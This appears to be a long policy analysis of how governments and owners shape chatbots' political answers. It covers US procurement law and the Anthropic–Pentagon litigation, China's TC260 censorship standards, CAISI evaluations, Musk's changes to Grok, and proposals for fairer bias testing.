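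| An agency cancels a contract because the developer's chief executive criticised the president | *Umbehr* | Unlawful, unless the agency would have cancelled anyway or its interests as a buyer outweigh the speech |
| An official threatens a lawsuit unless a public chatbot gives more favourable answers about the president | *Vullo* and *Moody* | Probably unlawful |

As the second row shows, the First Amendment does little to ensure that a government test is fair. If an agency's chatbot answers are the government's own speech, the agency may favor its own viewpoint in them, as it may in a press release. A contractor that failed a slanted test would probably do better to argue that the agency broke the contract or acted arbitrarily. The executive order's requirement that tools be nonpartisan would support that argument, although the order creates no right to sue.

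Models that people use to speak for themselves may be an exception. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded legal aid lawyers from challenging welfare laws, partly because those lawyers spoke for their clients and not for the government. A student at a military academy who drafts an essay with a government-supplied model is in a somewhat similar position, unlike an official who uses the same model to draft a public notice.

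The law is less clear when a requirement for the government's version of a model also affects the public one. Extra cost alone would probably not make the requirement unlawful, since the Court in *Rust* upheld rules that made clinics keep separate premises and accounts. Unlike the AIDS funding condition, a neutrality term does not make a developer profess a belief. But a developer that could not realistically maintain a second model would have a stronger case, because it could not keep the contract and still give the public different answers.

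Informal pressure is the hardest kind to challenge. Under *Vullo*, officials may say what they dislike, so a White House adviser may lawfully call DEI the main problem with AI models. A developer that changes its public chatbot in response has no cancelled contract to show a court. The Missouri attorney general's letters came much closer to the kind of threat that *Vullo* forbids, because they complained about one ranking of presidents and also raised a possible consumer law violation.

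### Vague terms and the loyalty-oath cases

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people have to guess what it forbids or if officials can enforce it however they like. Courts are stricter when a vague law affects speech, because people avoid saying lawful things to be safe. The Supreme Court developed much of this reasoning in Cold War cases about public employees who had to prove their loyalty. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), for example, it struck down an oath that required teachers in Washington State to promote respect for the flag and government institutions. The Court asked whether a teacher could break the oath by criticising the design of the state flag.

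*Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967) is the most important of these cases. Harry Keyishian, an English instructor at the state university in Buffalo, lost his job after refusing to certify that he was not a Communist. New York law also called for the dismissal of teachers for "treasonable or seditious" words or acts, and barred anyone who advocated the violent overthrow of the government. The Court ruled five to four that these terms were too vague, asking whether a teacher who carried the *Communist Manifesto* in the street would be advocating anarchy. It reasoned that teachers who could not tell what was prohibited would avoid anything that might get them dismissed. The Court also rejected the idea that a state could attach any condition it liked to a job it did not have to offer.

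A developer unsure what "ideological dogmas" and "unsolicited ideological content" cover has the same reason to avoid whole subjects as the teachers in *Keyishian* did. The government can't dismiss that case on the ground that it is acting as a buyer, because New York was acting as an employer.

Unlike New York's rules, which covered what teachers said and which groups they joined in their own time, a contract term can be limited to a product. A company can ask what a term means before it signs, and judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. The Court has also accepted some imprecise oaths. In *Cole v. Richardson* (1972), it upheld a promise to "oppose the overthrow" of the government by force because it read the words as a general commitment to lawful government.

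The closest precedent on vague spending terms favours the government. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), artists challenged a law that required a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that vague wording has less serious consequences when the government awards money than when it punishes people. It added that the case would be different if officials used such criteria to penalise disfavoured views.

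Courts are likely to uphold a vague neutrality term if the worst consequence for the contractor is that the agency buys another model. A contractor would have a better argument against the term if the government sought triple damages under the False Claims Act for a false assurance of neutrality, because that would punish the contractor rather than just end its payments. The current GSA clause is less open to challenge than the drafts were, although it still does not define "ideological content".

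Agencies can reduce the problem themselves by defining key terms in their contracts. Harper reports that the Defense Department memo of October 2026 suggests this, but the memo also lets each part of the department adapt the standard language to its own purchases, so the definitions may differ.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department went to court over a contract condition that concerned limits on use, not a bias score. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the Pentagon's ultimatum that the company allow use for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.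 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for products that could expose the government to sabotage or spying. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology", according to Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026), a commentary that strongly favours Anthropic. Hegseth's department formalised the designation in early March under two laws.

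Because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under one of those laws, Anthropic had to sue in two places. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

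| | San Francisco district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and the designation under a defence procurement law | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Reason for the government's action | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the department considered essential |
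| Whether a "risk" requires bad intent | Yes, under the narrower law | No, under the broader law |
| Result | Measures permanently blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin based her finding about motive largely on timing and the officials' own words. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that the government's technical case was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures had been taken. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could still reach its models after delivering them, which the government later abandoned. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing and exceeded its powers under the defence procurement law. She thought the government had used its power as a sovereign and not as a customer, so she did not apply the balancing test from *Umbehr*. She found that Anthropic would have won under that test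 too.

The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because of the refused term rather than the advocacy. It accepted that Anthropic had no "kill switch", but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and that the department cannot use an old version indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down during military operations.

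On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The September ruling is therefore the latest, and the designation it upheld remains in force.

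### What the dispute shows about retaliation

The dispute is good evidence that officials will go well beyond choosing another supplier. Hegseth's ban covered defence contractors' private business with Anthropic, even where it was unrelated to what the Pentagon bought. The dispute is much weaker evidence about political bias tests, because "woke" described the company and its attitude, not a measured lean in Claude's answers, and the courts did not rule on the Unbiased AI Principles or on whether a model's output is speech.

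Even the finding of retaliation is open to dispute. In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Michael Dorf compares Anthropic to a company that sells humane animal traps and refuses to let the government use them to kill wolves. He argues that punishing such a company would be retaliation for conduct, because refusing to take part in something is not speech. But he also thinks the attacks on Anthropic's "woke" views and rhetoric are evidence of a second, unlawful motive. The appeals court's reasoning resembles his argument about conduct, while Lin's resembles his argument about motive.

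A dispute over a model's political answers would involve speech more directly than one over weapons. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that building a Claude model involves expressing values, so forcing Anthropic to build one with different values would compel speech. The argument relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. It seems stronger against a demand to rewrite a model's answers on abortion than against a demand to permit surveillance. But Colorado's law applied to every business open to the public, whereas a developer can avoid a contract term by not selling to the government.

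The appeals court's approach could still help an agency that wanted to punish a developer over bias, because the agency could attribute its decision to the developer's refusal of a neutrality term rather than to the developer's politics. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Lin relied heavily on what Trump and Hegseth had posted, so a developer would have far less proof of an agency's motive if the agency suspended its model under the GSA clause without public comment.

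## Tests controlled by the Chinese state and by private developers

Chinese regulators have published what they object to, whereas an American agency can stop using a model under the GSA clause without explaining which answers it disliked. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must test whether their models violate "socialist core values", and official standards specify how many questions to ask and what score to reach. Private owners can also test models, with fewer formalities than either government. Elon Musk, for example, has promised an overnight change to xAI's chatbot Grok after disliking a single answer.

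### What the Chinese standards require

Technical committee TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which sets out how companies should assess a service when they file it with the authorities. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

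Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values":

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
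- spreading "false and harmful information"
- any other content that laws and regulations prohibit

Nine more risks concern discrimination. The remaining 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and inaccurate answers in services such as medical advice. Many democratic governments would agree with much of this list, but few would treat harm to the national image as a safety problem.

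The company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month and tests its model on random samples.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

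A model that refused every question would pass the first two tests but fail the third. The third test's questions must cover China's system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore can't comply by making its model avoid China altogether, because the model has to discuss the country's system without harming the country's image.

The content test is more lenient on politics than its 90% pass mark suggests. The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks under socialist values, or 400 in total. If a company included only those 400 in a bank of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could fail half of these and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is stricter, allowing only 15 errors in 300 questions.

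The standards also regulate training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the political risks. Human reviewers must then check at least 4,000 items of the training data, and at least 96% of those items must pass.

Under the 2024 document, the company can assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report, which the company submits to the authorities with its filing. The developer writes the questions and grades the answers, as American vendors do when they supply their own bias evaluations, but the state sets the categories and the passing scores. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, considers it unclear whether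 the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### How Chinese models answer

Chinese models often give the official view on sensitive subjects, especially in Chinese. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models and found propaganda framing in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of those from DeepSeek. A third model, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, but refused the ones on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese.

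Switching language does not always change a chatbot's answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, in which the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The two tests used different questions and probably different models, so both results could be right.

A high refusal rate could also come from general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) distinguishes such caution from political filtering by comparing each model's compliance rates for requests involving harmless political claims and requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the first kind and 18% of the second. Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than ten percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China. DeepSeek's drop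 is good evidence of political filtering because it is measured against the model's own compliance with requests involving harmless claims.

Other tests contain a political judgement of their own. All six Chinese models in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) failed a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, but the benchmark counts one position in that dispute as correct. DeepSeek's R1 model scored zero, and its written reasoning is more revealing than that score because it included the line "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", which reads like compliance with a rule.

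Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a correct answer by comparing a model with its competitors. In one of their two methods, an AI judge scores each answer for evasion, refusal and slanted framing. The deviation on question i, and the overall score D, are

dᵢ = target's score on question i − median score of the other models on question i

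D = median of all the dᵢ

In a test of 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, R1 deviated from the other models when the researchers used DeepSeek's own service, but not when they used a copy hosted by Amazon. This suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship to its service rather than to the underlying model. But the score D can miss censorship that affects a minority of questions. A model that answered 60 of the 100 like its competitors and censored the other 40 would score zero.

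There is also evidence of censorship in the models themselves. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, cites a study that found it in copies of R1 that the researchers ran on their own machines. In *Guided Intelligence*, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official messages from them. Pressure on a Chinese developer can therefore affect users outside China, even if they never use a Chinese company's service.

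None of these studies isolates the effect of the standards. Censorship laws predate the standards, and Chinese-language training text already contains much official material. The most suggestive evidence is a change in DeepSeek's R1. China Media Project (2025) found that the May 2025 version relied on political slogans where earlier versions had at least attempted a fuller answer. DeepSeek released that version about a month after the authorities issued the national standard that the company had helped draft, but it may have had other reasons for the change.

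### The Chinese and American rules compared

*Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) treats the US executive order, the TC260 document and Musk's influence on Grok as examples of the ideological capture of systems that people rely on for information. Both governments' rules make a model's political content a condition of doing business, but they differ in most other ways.

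| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ideology | "Socialist core values" | The executive order names DEI as a dogma to avoid, while the current GSA clause names no ideology |
| Published criteria | 31 risks, with rules for building and sampling the question banks | General principles, and benchmarks of the government's choosing |
| Numerical pass mark | 90%, 95% and 5% for the three tests | None |
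| Reach | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Models that federal agencies buy |
| Recourse | A company can explain why it missed a requirement and how it will meet it, but the 2024 document contains no appeal | Vendors get time to fix a problem before termination under the order, and can bring contract or constitutional claims, though the order creates no right to sue |

The pressure a test puts on developers depends mostly on how much of the market it covers. An American developer that fails a federal test can still sell to customers outside the federal government, while a Chinese developer that fails the state's test would have to give up the public in its home market. The 2024 document also requires companies that build on someone else's model to choose one already filed with the authorities, so a developer whose model isn't filed loses those business customers too.

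The Chinese rules are more precise than the American ones about criteria and pass marks. A company in Hangzhou can work out how many wrong answers its model may give, which a contractor in Virginia cannot do. But only the counting is precise. The phrase "harms the national image", applied to an answer about a failed dam, is as open to interpretation as "unsolicited ideological content", applied to an answer about hiring. A developer that fears the authorities will probably interpret both broadly.

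### How the United States measures Chinese narratives

The US government applies its own explicit ideological test to Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

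The underlying rates are lower than that ratio may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. DeepSeek's rates are also far below the 78% in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, probably because the questions and the definition of propaganda differed.

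CAISI's next evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question. An answer that aligned with one of four listed talking points would score 25%. Kimi averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST cautions that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since added questions and talking points.

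The method depends on CAISI being able to tell a party narrative from a claim that other people make for their own reasons. It also uses American models as the reference, and these may be subject to the same influence. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's controlled media affect Western models through their training data, although the research found no sign that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the models. A comparison would not detect any narrative that both groups of models repeat equally. CAISI also looks only for the CCP's narratives, so its score does not measure whether a model repeats US government narratives.

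CAISI also belongs to a government that wants its own industry to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results by saying "American AI dominates", and CAISI keeps some of its benchmarks private. Independent researchers have found bias in the same direction using different methods, so CAISI is probably right that DeepSeek's models favour official Chinese positions, though the size of the gap is less certain.

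### Grok and its owner

xAI describes Grok as committed to "political neutrality" and "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Musk has also promoted it as the most "based" chatbot, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains as the one least compromised by liberal dogma. The two aims are compatible while Grok leans left. Once it reaches the centre, making it less liberal also makes it less neutral.

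Several changes to Grok's system prompt favoured Musk's interests or opinions. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and said the block had been brief. Fortune (2025) reported that a new prompt in July instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Another instructed it to be "politically incorrect". The Decoder reports that Musk's interventions sometimes led to extreme or offensive statements, which xAI later rolled back.

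After Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern that Musk often raises, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. Musk could have the model changed overnight because of one answer, whereas the Missouri attorney general, who had also judged chatbots by one question, could only write letters to the developers.

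The New York Times measured the effect of these prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). xAI could change Grok's politics within days, but not always in the direction Musk wanted, as about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Later adjustments brought Grok closer to neutrality, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

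Measurements from 2026 don't show a consistent conservative lean in Grok either. It often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test, and liberals and conservatives in Stray and colleagues' study approved of it about equally. Khetan and Khetan, however, rated it the only right-leaning model among eight. These studies used different versions of Grok and different neutral points, and Musk's critics and defenders can each cite results that support them.

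Outsiders can at least detect a change that a developer does not announce. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, ask a model the same questions many times on two occasions and convert the answers into numerical representations of their meaning. They then repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two batches to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. In 50 trials based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the method detected all 37 altered prompts and flagged none of the 13 unchanged ones. It does not show whether an alteration made the answers more or less biased, and it requires a set of answers from before the change.

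### An encyclopedia written by Grok

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Researchers can compare its published articles with Wikipedia's without making the model choose between set answers or inventing a user's question.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians who had served in governments around the world in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*. They told four AI judges that a neutral article presents all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, does not take sides, separates facts from opinions, avoids judgemental or persuasive language, and does not exaggerate fringe views or state seriously contested claims as facts. Each judge rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

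The judges came from four developers, including xAI itself. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, but they differed greatly in strictness.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% |

If a buyer required 80% of articles to be neutral, both encyclopedias would pass with DeepSeek as the judge and both would fail with Claude or Grok. Only Mistral's ratings would put one above the threshold and the other below it. The ranking is much more reliable than any of the percentages, and Grok's agreement with it is hard to explain as bias against xAI.

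Vlahos and colleagues then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. On Grokipedia, politicians whose party was one standard deviation further to the economic right had ratings 0.22 points more favourable, if the party's other positions were equal. Politicians from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people were treated less favourably on Grokipedia and more favourably on Wikipedia. Ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but only 6% in Wikipedia's.

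The definition of neutrality in the prompt comes from Wikipedia's own policy, which could favor Wikipedia over Grokipedia. When the researchers removed the definition for 100 pairs of articles, 94% of the ratings kept the same direction. This partly addresses the concern, but the judges may have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training, since developers commonly train models on its text. Nobody has yet compared the ratings with human readers' judgments.

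A study from November 2026 found a different pattern. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used software that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. They applied it to the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For the 1,022 with voting records in Congress, they compared the results with a standard score that runs from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive):

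shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia = 0.067 + 0.227 × politician's score

A liberal at -0.6 would move left by about 0.07 and a conservative at +0.6 would move right by about 0.20. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' existing positions and does not favour a party, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician the way their supporters would. Their formula only partly supports this, because a politician at zero would still move right by 0.067. The software also cannot distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them.

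The study found no sign that Grokipedia rewards Musk's political allies. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. With so few politicians, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result is evidence against the simplest theory, that Musk has Grok write propaganda for the candidates he funds.

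### Explicit and unstated standards

China's standards are explicit enough that developers can train a model to change its answers on Tiananmen and Taiwan and leave the rest alone, which is roughly what *InfoOps Bench* found in DeepSeek's models. Under a vague neutrality rule, a developer has to guess which answers would break the rule and may make its model cautious about whole subjects. China's standards probably distort answers on fewer subjects than a vague rule would, but to a greater degree.

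An explicit test also makes its bias easier to see. Nobody would take a pass under China's standards as proof that a model is politically neutral, and researchers know which topics to examine. An American agency that failed models only for left-wing answers could still call the models that passed unbiased, and critics would need its questions and results to prove otherwise. But an honest official can apply a neutrality rule fairly, whereas China's rule, even when applied honestly, is unfair to anyone who wants to argue against the socialist system.

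Musk's control of Grok resembles the vague test, since he promises neutrality but publishes no criteria for it. He also owns the model, so he can change it without threatening a penalty, and nobody has a contract that would let them object. His power is narrower in that he cannot suspend a competitor's model, and a user who dislikes Grok can switch to another chatbot in a minute.

That choice protects people less when they don't know where an answer came from. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures that Koch and Posztos quote, so its slant can reach people who have never opened Grok.

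## Ways to limit the tester's discretion

China's rules set exact pass marks and still impose an ideology, because the state also decides what counts as a wrong answer. An American agency that wants people to trust its verdicts on bias would have to give up some control over the scoring and the content of its test. Several safeguards could help it do so, though none works in every case.

### Why vendors' documents are not enough

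The OMB memo allows an agency to rely on vendors' documents instead of running a test, but the vendor then decides what to measure and report.

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open questions about their AI system. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed FactSheets. Of these, 21 gave no performance results, and no vendor reported an evaluation on a public dataset. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Vendors told the researchers that they saw the form partly as a way to promote their product, and that competitors might obtain detailed answers through public records laws. Some had built on another company's model and knew little about its training.

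The FactSheets cover AI systems in general, but a vendor has even less reason to volunteer evidence of political bias than of other problems. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheets to start a conversation with the vendor and adding independent audits, pilots or tests.

Disclosing the system prompt has a similar weakness. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and examined Executive Order 14319 as a case study. They found disagreement about what system prompts can achieve, and they warn that policies based on them may give a "false sense of control".

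### Committing to a test in advance

An agency that runs a test can publish the questions, the scoring instructions and the version of the judge model beforehand. Anyone could then count how many questions concern race and how many concern taxes, and the agency could not quietly switch to harder questions for a vendor it disliked. But it could still write slanted questions, or try ten versions of the test in private and publish the one that gives the result it wants.

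Scientists limit this kind of discretion by preregistering their studies, which means publicly committing to a method before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template that covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the judge's instructions, how refusals are handled and the rule for reaching a conclusion. The template also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried first. For a political bias test, it would also need to include the point counted as neutral and the pass mark.

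A tester can still break such a commitment. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against Australian clinical policy, set a pass mark of 90% before running any model, then raised it to 95% two months later, when some results were already known. The change was disclosed, but an agency could do the same to fail a particular vendor. A contract could prevent this by applying any new pass mark only to later tests.

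Under the same benchmark's rule, the whole range of uncertainty around a model's score must be above the threshold for the model to clear that threshold. Suppose a model treats both sides evenly in 188 of 200 paired prompts, or 94%. The range is about 90% to 96.5%, so with a pass mark of 95% the model would neither pass nor fail, and the agency would have to test more pairs.

### Opposing groups and separate issues

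An agency could give up control of the questions by asking a conservative and a progressive organisation to nominate 50 each. Each organisation could then strike out ten of the other's, much as American lawyers can reject some potential jurors. A group that wanted the model to look left-wing would strike questions on which the model leaned right, and its opponents would do the reverse. The limit of ten would stop either group from removing a whole subject, such as abortion.

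This fails if the agency picks a weak or friendly organisation to represent its opponents. Two organisations may also share an interest in leaving out questions that embarrass both main parties. Following the idea of equal approval, the agency could partly check for this by asking members of the public on each side whether the final list is fair.

Reporting each issue separately keeps the tester from choosing how much each one counts toward an overall score. In the multilingual test by Amayuelas and colleagues, for example, the results on gender, immigration and climate change were much worse than the overall result. An agency buying a model to answer questions about visas needs the immigration result more than the overall one.

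However, more results mean more failures by chance. If a fair model had a 5% chance of failing each of 20 issues, it would have a 64% chance of failing at least one. An official who wanted to reject the model could then cite only that issue. The tester should therefore state in advance how many failures matter, and whether they must all lean the same way.

### A robustness report

Even when both sides accept the questions, the tester has to choose a wording, a judge and a neutral point, and other choices may be just as reasonable. A robustness report gives the share of all defensible combinations in which the model passes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect models' safety scores, took a similar approach. It ran 18 versions of its main analysis by combining three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers.

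Results can differ between versions of a test. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to be influenced by a number seen just before making an estimate. Depending on the version, the models appeared to have a strong anchoring bias, none, or the opposite bias.

An invented example shows how a robustness report differs from a single verdict. A tester has three sets of questions, two wordings, two AI judges and three neutral points, for 36 combinations in all. Scores run from -2 (left) to +2 (right), and a model passes if its score is within 0.5 of the neutral point. With the first wording and the first judge, Model A scores -0.6 on social questions, -0.2 on economic questions and -0.4 on a mixed set. Model B scores 0.5 further left on each. The second wording moves every score 0.1 to the left, and the second judge moves every score 0.2 to the right.

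| Combinations included | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Social questions | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Economic questions | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Mixed questions | 10 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| First wording | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Second wording | 14 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| First judge | 12 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Second judge | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Neutral point -0.2 (public opinion) | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
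| Neutral point 0 (centre of the scale) | 10 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Neutral point +0.2 (midpoint between parties) | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **All combinations** | **28 of 36 (78%)** | **5 of 36 (14%)** |

A tester who published a single verdict could use the social questions, the first judge and a neutral point of 0, and truthfully report that both models failed. With the economic questions, the first wording, the second judge and the same neutral point, the tester could truthfully report that both passed. The full report shows that Model B fails under almost every way of measuring, while the verdict on Model A depends on the tester's choices.

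The rows also show which choices affect the results enough to be worth debating. Changing the wording does not change Model A's total, but moving the neutral point from -0.2 to +0.2 halves its passes. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) includes similar charts for economic and social research, marking the three choices that most often overturned each result.

A report should also give the direction of the failures. In the example, all 39 failures are to the left, so the tester's choices affect whether a model passes but not which way it appears to lean. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) similarly found that measures of bias were often unstable across prompts, but that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left.

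The extra combinations take little extra work, since a second judge can score the same answers and a new neutral point requires only arithmetic. The tester should also repeat each combination. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 coding and maths prompts, then reran the comparison with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result changed on 21.2% of the prompts, either from one winner to the other or between a win and a tie. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

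Changing the judge's instructions had a larger effect. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. In a test like Anthropic's, where two similarly helpful answers count as a pass, such a change could raise a model's score even if the model stayed the same.

Using several AI judges may not be enough. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that results were more similar between benchmarks both scored by an AI judge than between benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A robustness report should therefore include human ratings of at least a sample of answers.

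The tester can influence the percentage in a robustness report by choosing which combinations to include, so it is not the probability that a model is neutral. Adding four more neutral points to the right of centre, for example, would make Model A look much worse. Vaccaro warns that researchers can create an "illusion of robustness" by reporting a few agreeing results from a much larger set. One solution is to let two opposing groups each nominate combinations, and to publish the results for each list. An agency might then reject only models that fail most combinations on both lists.

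### Secret questions and training to the test

The strongest objection to publishing a test is that developers can train their models to pass it. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites evidence from other fields. When researchers wrote new school maths problems to match a well-known public test, some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. Companies also tested as many as 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and released only the one that scored best.

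But training to a test can also produce the improvement the buyer wants. Phan and colleagues trained a small model on their own measures, and its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses quite different prompts, rose from 82% to 98%. A buyer has no reason to object if a model learns to treat both sides fairly on questions it wasn't trained on.

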